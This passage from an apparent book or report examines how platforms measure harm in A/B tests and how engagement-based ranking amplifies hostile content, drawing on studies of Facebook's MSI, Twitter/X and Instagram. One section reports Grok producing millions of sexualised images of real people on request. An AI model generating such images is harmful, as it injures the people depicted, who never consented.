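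Hohnhold and colleagues describe the studies as expensive and a lot of work, and each one gave their model a single data point. But advertising revenue depended on the answer, and other companies have run similar studies for the same reason. Pandora, the music service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months, as Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Facebook has kept a group of users without ads, and Collis used this group as a ready-made experiment in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. The *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* lists 13,436 people who had never seen an ad in their news feed, in an experiment lasting nine years.

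A long holdout also helps with rare harms, because cases accumulate. If one in 100,000 of the video app's users suffers the serious injury every two weeks, about 26 in 100,000 will suffer it over a year, provided new people keep getting hurt at the same rate. The company would then need about 6 million users per group, which it has, instead of 160 million. But it couldn't do this for thousands of changes, because engineers would have to keep every old version working. Holding back many changes at once, as Netflix does, would leave fewer old versions to maintain but wouldn't show which change caused the harm. If a company came to suspect that one version was hurting people, it would also have to decide whether to leave anyone on it.

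### Harm to a few users

Suppose a new setting makes 2% of users sleep an hour less each night, while the other 98% sleep two minutes longer. Average sleep rises by about 46 seconds. The company would record an improvement, though on an app with 100 million users, two million people would be losing an hour of sleep a night.

Meta has found that exposure to potentially harmful posts is very uneven. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers. Meta surveyed them during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled by hand what they saw on Instagram over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts that dwelt on bodies or disordered eating made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The overall average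 was about 4.7%, which describes neither group well.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers feel bad or whether teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. The company could test this by randomly choosing some of these teenagers to see fewer of the posts, then asking both groups the same questions. But it would have to analyse the vulnerable users separately. If they make up 1% of users, the whole experiment needs 100 times as many people to have the same statistical power within that group. And if analysts check 20 subgroups, they should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

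Studying heavy users separately is more practical, because companies know how much everyone uses the product. But they have to identify heavy users from their behaviour before the test, since the change being tested may turn light users into heavy ones. Heavy use is also difficult to interpret without random assignment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes an earlier trial in which participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely, while longer chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. The participants had chosen how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which the worst patterns began with people who had a history of problematic chatbot use, or who became attached easily and had little social life.

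### Harm that spreads between groups or falls outside them

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other users have, which is often false on a social platform. Suppose a new setting makes people send crueller messages, and those messages are equally likely to reach the treatment and control groups. Both groups then see the same increase in cruelty, so comparing the messages they receive shows no effect.

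Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has measured how much this can distort a result. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, run side by side, that tested the same changes meant to encourage sharing. In the first, Kuaishou assigned individual users at random, and the changes appeared to increase sharing by 7.8%. In the second, it assigned whole clusters of connected users, and the increase was 26.6%. In the first experiment, about half of the shares that treated users sent to people in the test went to the control group, and some of those people then shared more themselves. In the cluster experiment, 90% of such shares stayed within the treatment group.

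Randomizing by cluster instead of by user makes estimates less precise. Kuaishou's roughly 370 million users were grouped into only 73,340 clusters, and members of a cluster tend to behave alike. After 28 days the estimated effect on whether users kept returning was 0.17%, with an interval from −0.32% to 0.66%. Min and colleagues narrowed the interval by adjusting for behaviour before the test, which removed about 94% of the variance. This adjustment works best when past behaviour predicts the outcome well, which it may not do for a rare harm that someone experiences for the first time. The clusters were also poorly isolated, since more than half of all sharing on the platform crossed their boundaries.

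Researchers have used the same approach to study harm. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) grouped users by who had mentioned whom, assigned clusters at random, and varied the assignment within them, so that some users had many contacts who received the messages and others had few. This separated the messages' effect on recipients from their effect on recipients' contacts, assuming that influence travels mainly through direct ties.

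People can also suffer because of a product they don't use. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would accept to give up TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted $55 on average if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $24 to have all the participating students at their university, themselves included, leave together. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. Many students apparently used the apps partly because being the only one left out would be worse. An ordinary A/B test can't measure that harm, because people in both groups are still surrounded by other users. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part, though, and they may dislike social media more than other students do.

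The harm to outsiders can be much more direct. Between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on X, posted more than 4.4 million images after users flooded it with requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the company had just had its highest engagement ever over four days. An A/B test of the image tool would have counted the extra activity of the people making requests but missed the distress of a woman in one of the photographs who had no account.

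### Harm without an agreed definition

Two engineers will agree on how many minutes someone watched, but they may disagree about whether a picture is sexualised. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, and called this estimate conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, put the share of sexualised images at 65%, but it included men and children as well as women, and counted people in underwear or swimwear. Either definition could work in an A/B test if the company applied it equally to both groups, but a product team could still dispute the result by disputing the definition.

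Experts disagree as well. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable. What a company's software can find also depends on the company's definitions. Meta built its screening tools to catch posts that broke Instagram's rules, and in the study of teenagers those tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" posts that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had only recently started work on software to detect such posts.

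### How much the difficulty explains

These problems explain why harm tests are less precise than product tests, but they explain low coverage much less well. A company that cannot detect a 10% rise in a rare injury can still look for a larger rise, and a test with 1.1 million users per group would probably catch a tripling. Experiments are often already large enough to detect changes in precursors to harm. For example, an experiment that can measure watch time to within 0.5% has several times as many users as it needs to detect a 10% rise in the share who see a video encouraging self-harm. The main remaining cost is labelling the videos, and Pinterest has shown that a company can spread a fixed labelling budget over many more experiments.

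The difficulty of measuring harm explains the Grok case even less well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate needed a random sample of only 20,000 images. Once there is a definition of what to count, that is enough to estimate a share of 65% to within one percentage point. X had all the images and could have counted them sooner. The count wouldn't have measured how much the women suffered, but the company didn't need to know that to see that something had gone badly wrong.

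Poor measurement gives companies one good reason to limit the authority of safety tests. If a company tracked 20 unrelated harm metrics and blocked every change that caused a statistically significant worsening in any of them, about 40% of harmless changes would fail by chance. If it demanded proof that no rare injury had risen by 10%, it could launch almost nothing. But a company could block changes that worsen two or three well-measured precursors of harm, require someone outside the product team to review other warnings, and decide in advance what happens when a result is unclear. Spotify's rule for guardrail metrics blocks a change if the data cannot rule out a drop larger than the agreed tolerance. A video app could apply the same rule to increases in the share of teenagers who see videos about self-harm.

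## How ranking by engagement can amplify harmful content

Exposure to harmful posts is a precursor of harm that a platform can measure well, and that exposure depends heavily on how the platform ranks posts. A social network has far more posts for each user than they will ever read, so software has to order them. Engagement-based ranking orders them mainly by how much engagement a model predicts each one will produce. If this gives some content more exposure than a simpler rule would, such as showing the newest posts first, researchers call the extra exposure amplification.

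### The ranking score

For each post that could appear in a user's feed, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance that the user will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The company gives each action a weight, which is the number of points it is worth. The software multiplies each chance by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

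A system that ranks by engagement scores each post on the engagement it is predicted to get and puts the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Twitter is now called X, and its published ranking code still computes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

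Suppose a social network gives 1 point for a like, 15 for a comment and 5 for a reshare, and has to choose between two posts for the top of someone's feed.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.375. The angry post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.75, so it ranks first. But if 1,000 similar users saw both posts, the photo would get about 215 likes, comments and reshares in total, and the angry post about 110.

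Which post ranks higher depends on how much weight a comment gets. If that weight is c, the photo scores 0.225 + 0.01c and the angry post scores 0.15 + 0.04c, so the angry post ranks higher whenever c is above 2.5. An engineer who raised c from 2 to 15 to encourage conversation would move the angry post above the photo without having looked at either one.

A comment adds the same number of points to this score whether it congratulates the author or calls the author an idiot. A company can adjust the score to account for negative reactions, for example by subtracting points for the chance that the user will hide the post. If 1% of users would hide the angry post and almost nobody would hide the photo, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed 37.5 points to put the photo first. Someone at the company would have to argue for a penalty that large, which is two and a half times what a comment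 earns.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than they used to. The company decided to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN, Metz describes how MSI worked, using internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen. In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and an RSVP to an event was worth 15. A comment, message or reshare that Facebook considered "significant" was worth 30, and a comment could qualify if it had about five different words.

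Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before this adjustment, the family photo above would score 0.525 with Facebook's weights and the angry post 1.35. If the photo's responses all came from relatives and counted in full, while the angry post's all came from strangers, the angry post would drop to 0.405 and rank below the photo. It would still rank above the photo if its responses came from members of the same group, and by a wider margin if they came from relatives.

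Facebook built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who had responded than about how, which supported the multiplier for closeness. Many placed little value on having a post reshared. Facebook also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments to predict how much more people would post after getting the extra feedback. So the weights partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which is a commercial goal.

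Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that this research looked limited because the internal note did not mention asking users about the content of posts and comments. Even if people value getting comments, a ranking that rewards comments could produce more arguments rather than more conversations. A Facebook spokeswoman said that "a significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that the company had tested it three times at different strengths on a subset of users before the launch.

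Facebook measured MSI's commercial results in detail, and they were good. A research note from November 2019 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics", including the number of daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. The measurements were precise enough that by April 2018, three months after the launch, Facebook knew MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video.

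The evidence about hostility came later and was much rougher. In November 2018 an employee analysed posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The employee found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. In a memo, the employee compared the feed to fast food and warned that some publishers would maximise profit "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". This was a correlation, whereas the Android finding led to a change of strategy in several countries. Facebook may have done earlier safety work that did not leak, but the published documents fit the pattern of testing products precisely and measuring harm late and indirectly.

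Facebook later revised the weights several times. In December 2019 an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar saw a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, although it earned as many points as any other reaction. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would soon be worth nothing. The company also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

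These changes removed some perverse rewards but left the larger one, for comments, in place. If every like on the angry post in the example were an angry reaction worth nothing, the post would still score 0.70, because most of its points come from comments. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed that replies counted most and called the formula very similar to MSI, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

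### How users and creators respond

Users can respond only to posts they see, so today's ranking affects the behaviour the company will use for tomorrow's predictions. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news platform to study this. They gave each article and reader a position from extreme left to extreme right. Readers chose an article from a ranked list and could then highlight it, which stood for liking or sharing. A click added 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight added a further η, the reward for active engagement. With η at 100, one reader who clicked and highlighted counted as much as 101 who only clicked.

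Another setting, λ, controlled personalization. At 0, everyone saw the same list, which every click affected. At 1, readers on the left, in the centre and on the right each saw a list based only on their own group's behaviour.

Data from human readers supported the assumptions that people click more on articles near the top, prefer articles that match their politics, and highlight more if their views are extreme. D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations of 250 artificial readers for each combination of settings. With strong personalization and a large reward for highlighting, the articles that extreme readers liked rose up the list, where moderate readers on the same side saw them and clicked on them more. The articles that left-wing and right-wing readers chose grew further apart. An experiment with human participants supported the prediction. It compared a neutral list with one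 that had both features at high settings, so only the simulations can separate their effects. The experiment measured what people chose to read, not whether their opinions changed.

People who write posts also learn what the ranking rewards. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* gives an example first reported by The Wall Street Journal. A BuzzFeed article about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" got tens of thousands of comments and shares, while the site's pieces on news, self-care and animals got fewer. An editor who sees those numbers has a reason to commission more articles like the first. Even readers who never comment will then have more such articles in their feeds, because more are being published.

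Several European political parties complained to Facebook that the 2018 change had made politics worse, according to an internal note from April 2019 that Metz quotes. They said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen sharply, so they published "far more negative content than before". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

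This evidence is suggestive, but the figures come from the parties themselves, and a party that has started attacking its opponents more may prefer to blame Facebook. There is also no unaffected group of parties to compare them with. An ordinary A/B test could not have shown whether the new ranking changed what parties posted, because a party writes the same posts for users in both groups. If only 1% of Polish users had the new ranking, the party would also have had little reason to change its posts.

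### What the feed shows

People who complain that platforms amplify harmful content may be making several claims: that ranking increases exposure to such content, that users do not want it, that seeing it changes users' attitudes or wellbeing, or that the company intended all this. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test exposure by comparing two feeds, and they can find out what users want by asking them about the posts. To test for changes in attitudes, they need an experiment that alters what people see. Evidence about intent comes mostly from internal documents.

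An audit by Milli and colleagues gives some of the best evidence on what ranking shows people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings for newest-first tweets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. If ratings followed a normal curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the newest-first ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each.

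The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Comparing Twitter's ranking with newest-first order may also understate the ranking's effect, because the ranking had already influenced which users people followed and what the users they followed had learned to post.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform later in 2023, after it had become X. Some participants installed software that captured the first 100 posts in both the ranked feed and the newest-first feed. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed, compared with 2,781 in the newest-first feed. Posts from political activists were about 27% more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Conservative posts were 20% more common, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Political content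 of either kind isn't harmful in itself, but X told the British Parliament that it does not make this sort of measurement.

During the 2020 US election, Facebook's ranked feed amplified one kind of harmful content and reduced another. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (GW's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, 2023) summarises an experiment in which researchers from Meta and several universities gave some consenting users a newest-first feed for three months. Compared with Facebook users who had the ranked feed, these users' exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

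Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, many of them during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not mention these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% over that period. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less without them. This calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly, but it suggests that the emergency changes explain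 only part of the difference.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because Facebook's feed also used quality filters, such as the one against clickbait. Nearly all of this research concerns politics, so it provides little evidence about whether ranking by engagement shows people more posts about self-harm or eating disorders.

### What users want

Facebook's main reply is that users shape their own feeds. In *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg (2021), then its vice president of global affairs, described ranking as a partnership between people and algorithms. In a passage reprinted by SmartCompany, he wrote that the feed consists mainly of posts from the friends, Pages and Groups that people choose. Users clearly have some influence, because two people who follow different accounts will see very different feeds however the platform ranks them.

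Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see particular tweets. Overall, participants wanted to see the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking slightly more than those in a newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the political tweets selected by the ranking less than the political tweets in the newest-first feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A product test that measures time spent rather than survey answers could count an argument that someone regrets joining as a success.

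The ranked feed made readers feel more of all four emotions measured (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness), and anger increased most. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since a platform presumably wants them to come back.

Whom people choose to follow also depends partly on the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from X's newest-first feed to its ranked feed made people more likely to follow conservative political activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in the newest-first feed too, where they would look like the user's own choice.

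Giving users what they say they want may not make feeds less divisive. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets according to their survey answers. The top ten became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The reordering drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

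### Effects on attitudes and wellbeing

The 2020 experiments found almost no effect on attitudes. People who spent three months with the newest-first feed used Facebook and Instagram less, but they did not become measurably less polarised. Iyer describes two other experiments from the same project, one that removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and another that cut posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and Pages by about a third. Neither detectably changed polarisation.

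These experiments changed individual participants' feeds but not the rest of the network. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds and shared posts from them, and publishers still wrote for the ordinary ranking. Three months may also be too short to change people's minds, which is difficult during a bitter election. Participants were also volunteers, and in the experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

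Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation: the 2020 experiments could have missed an effect that had already happened. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or newest-first feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. For example, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no detectable effect. If people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking, turning it off will not undo its influence.

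That explanation is plausible, but people who start with a newest-first feed have chosen it and may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but this does not rule out differences in personality. Neither switch affected hostility between parties, party loyalty or wellbeing.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 that targeted specific posts instead of changing the whole ranking. 1,256 American users installed a browser extension. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post that showed at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added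 more for others for seven days, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The change also raised or lowered their anger while they were reading by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their sadness by about 4, but there was no detectable effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. Science published the results in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

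Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as one would expect if the posts were responsible. The participants may have used X for politics more than most people do, since Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

A larger study followed during the 2024 election campaign. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also pushed down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about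 each party, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Adding news and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage had the largest individual effects, at 0.044 SD and 0.042 SD respectively. The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

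The result on polarization would be weak evidence on its own, because it only just reached significance and the study had ten main outcomes, which made a false positive on one of them quite possible. But the estimates for all five rankings moved in the same direction, and the result agrees with the earlier experiment on X. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because creators would have a reason to adapt. Their extension also worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

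They compare the 1.5 degrees to about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, where the gap has grown by around 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. The comparison makes the effect sound large, but it also supports what a Facebook spokesperson told Fox Business, that some partisan divisions had been growing "long before platforms like Facebook even existed". Half of those four decades passed before Facebook was widely used, so the company cannot have started the trend, though it could have added to it. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that Meta has been rebutting the claim that platforms are the main driver of polarization, which no serious critic makes.

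The newest results from the 2020 project again show little effect. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes an experiment on nearly 16,000 volunteers. For half of them, researchers removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% over three months, but the researchers detected no change in any of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims.

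The treatment was small for most people, removing only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. In the 2024 experiment on X, by comparison, hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the extension moved them down. Exposure to untrustworthy sources was uneven. They supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content from Pages and groups for the most exposed 2.5% of users. The experiment found no change among heavy consumers either, though with less precision. Fact-checkers also miss many untrustworthy sources, and the experiment counted all of these as trustworthy.

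Meta's part in the 2020 project has long been disputed. The outside academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic team, later welcomed the browser-extension method. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) notes that experiments on real platforms generally need the company's cooperation, which it rarely gives. Extensions avoid that problem, but they cannot change what creators post or what other users see. Only the platform could test those effects, for example by changing the ranking for a whole country.

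### What other rankings cost in engagement

If less hostile feeds drove users away, platforms would have a commercial reason not to adopt them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their study was too small to settle the question. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That rate is more than a third lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calling it "not significant" could hide a commercial loss, just as the same label hid a possible rise in harm on the imaginary video app's results page.

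Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. For someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, 22 seconds is 1.2%, twice the gain that led the video app to launch its new setting. Facebook could reasonably regard this as a real loss. X's existing ranking, however, was apparently not the best possible one even for keeping people on the site. We can't tell from the study how much of the fall in polarization came from X, because it changed each participant's feeds on all three platforms at once.

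Users also rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. A company running a product test would count that against the change, and would miss the benefit unless the test included a question about political opponents.

### What Facebook intended

These experiments cannot show what a company intended. Facebook's spokesperson said the 2018 change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends. The documents from late 2017 are consistent with that goal, and with wanting to reverse the fall in engagement. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, said at the time that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent and undervaluing their interactions with one another. The data scientists who criticised the results internally called them "unhealthy side effects", a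 phrase that usually implies the effects were unintended.

The claim that Facebook did not know is much harder to defend. The memo on outrage circulated within a year of the launch, and the complaints from political parties reached the company a few months later. Facebook did change the weights, although Mark Zuckerberg reportedly resisted some proposals. According to a planning document from July 2020, staff had asked the communications department whether valuing an angry reaction at 0 or 0.5 points was "more externally defendable". This shows that reputation influenced the choice, though other considerations may have too.

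Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told The Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Under that arrangement, the ranking could keep rewarding engagement until the team had found a specific harm and a way to mitigate it.

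## The unequal burden of proof on safety changes

A technology company will often launch a change meant to increase use unless a test shows that it does harm. When staff propose a change to reduce harm, the company may require evidence both that it works and that it barely reduces engagement or revenue. Those staff then carry a heavier burden of proof, because the company rejects their proposals whenever the evidence is unclear.

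### One comparison, run in both directions

The imaginary video app doubled the share of videos from unfamiliar accounts to one in five because watch time rose 0.6% in the test and a 3% rise in reports of harmful videos was not statistically significant.

Suppose instead that the app had always used the one-in-five setting, and a safety engineer proposed lowering it to one in ten. The same test would give almost the same numbers with the signs reversed. Watch time would fall about 0.6%, and reports would fall about 3%, with an interval from roughly −10% to +5%. The manager would see a significant loss in watch time and no significant reduction in reports, and would reject the change. The app therefore ends up with the one-in-five setting whichever setting it starts with. Reluctance to change things can't explain this, since it would have kept the one-in-ten setting in the original test.

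In an ordinary trade-off, the company measures both effects and compares them in the same unit. It might decide to give up to 0.3% of watch time for each 1% cut in harmful-video reports. The estimated 3% cut would then justify losing 0.9% of watch time, more than the 0.6% actually lost, so the company would choose the one-in-ten setting in both cases. If it would give up only 0.1% for each 1% cut, it would choose the one-in-five setting in both. People can reasonably disagree about the rate, and a company that cares little about harm will choose a low one, but its choice of setting no longer depends on who proposed the change.

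Showing that a company applies an unequal burden of proof requires evidence about how it treats both safety changes and commercial ones. A rejected safety feature proves little by itself, because most promising product ideas fail their tests and some safety ideas are bad.

### Facebook's ranking fixes

After the 2016 US election, Facebook set up teams to reduce false news, spam and similar problems in the feed. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that every significant proposal from these teams needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as from engineering managers. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, Mark Zuckerberg decided.

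One proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of content that extremely active users favoured disproportionately. Facebook's ranking learned from likes, comments and shares, so someone who reacted to 1,500 posts influenced it far more than someone who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were much more partisan than average, and some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, and other executives reportedly objected that the change might hurt a hypothetical Girl Scout troop that shared many posts to sell cookies. Zuckerberg approved it at one-fifth of its proposed strength.

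Kaplan told the reporters that he did not remember the Girl Scout example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. He said he had approved some changes and had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process, said there was a reasonable concern that engineers would let their politics influence the platform. Some objections were political rather than commercial, because several proposals would have affected conservative publishers in the United States more than liberal ones at a time when Republicans were already accusing Facebook of bias.

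A hypothetical side effect helped weaken a safety change. Staff on another project, Common Ground, expected commercial resistance and warned in 2018 that some of their own ideas for reducing hostility were "antigrowth". Horwitz and Seetharaman mention no similar review for changes meant to raise engagement, though they were reporting on safety proposals.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Facebook, which in 2018 adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) for ranking posts. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to follow a proposal to weaken one part of it, "downstream MSI". This part moved a post up the feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Facebook's researchers had found that false, toxic and violent content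 was unusually common among reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, weakening downstream MSI reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

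Facebook could block the fix for reducing MSI, but it had been more lenient with MSI itself. In the summer of 2018, a few months after adopting MSI, the company repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Facebook kept the ranking, which was doing well commercially.

The evidence is limited because Stepanov's memo does not define "material", so Zuckerberg may have been willing to accept a small loss. He had also accepted some commercial cost in 2018, when he said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw ranking, said that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. This is an ordinary trade-off, but Facebook applied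 that reasoning more broadly only 16 months after Stepanov's memo.

### Hiding like counts

Project Daisy tested hiding a post's like count from everyone except its author. Facebook and Instagram announced it in November 2019 as a way to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they got. Internal documents also mention improving the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, gives the results, with the margin of error in brackets.

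| | Instagram | Facebook (Australia only) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |

Hiding likes probably reduced Instagram's revenue by between 0.1% and 1.9%. Facebook's test was too imprecise to show whether revenue fell, and the effect could have been anything from a 2.5% drop to a 2% rise. Likes became less important to Instagram users, and teenagers on both platforms noticed benefits for themselves and others. But users also found it harder to spot popular posts. One participant said they might skip a meme unless they could see it had a hundred thousand likes.

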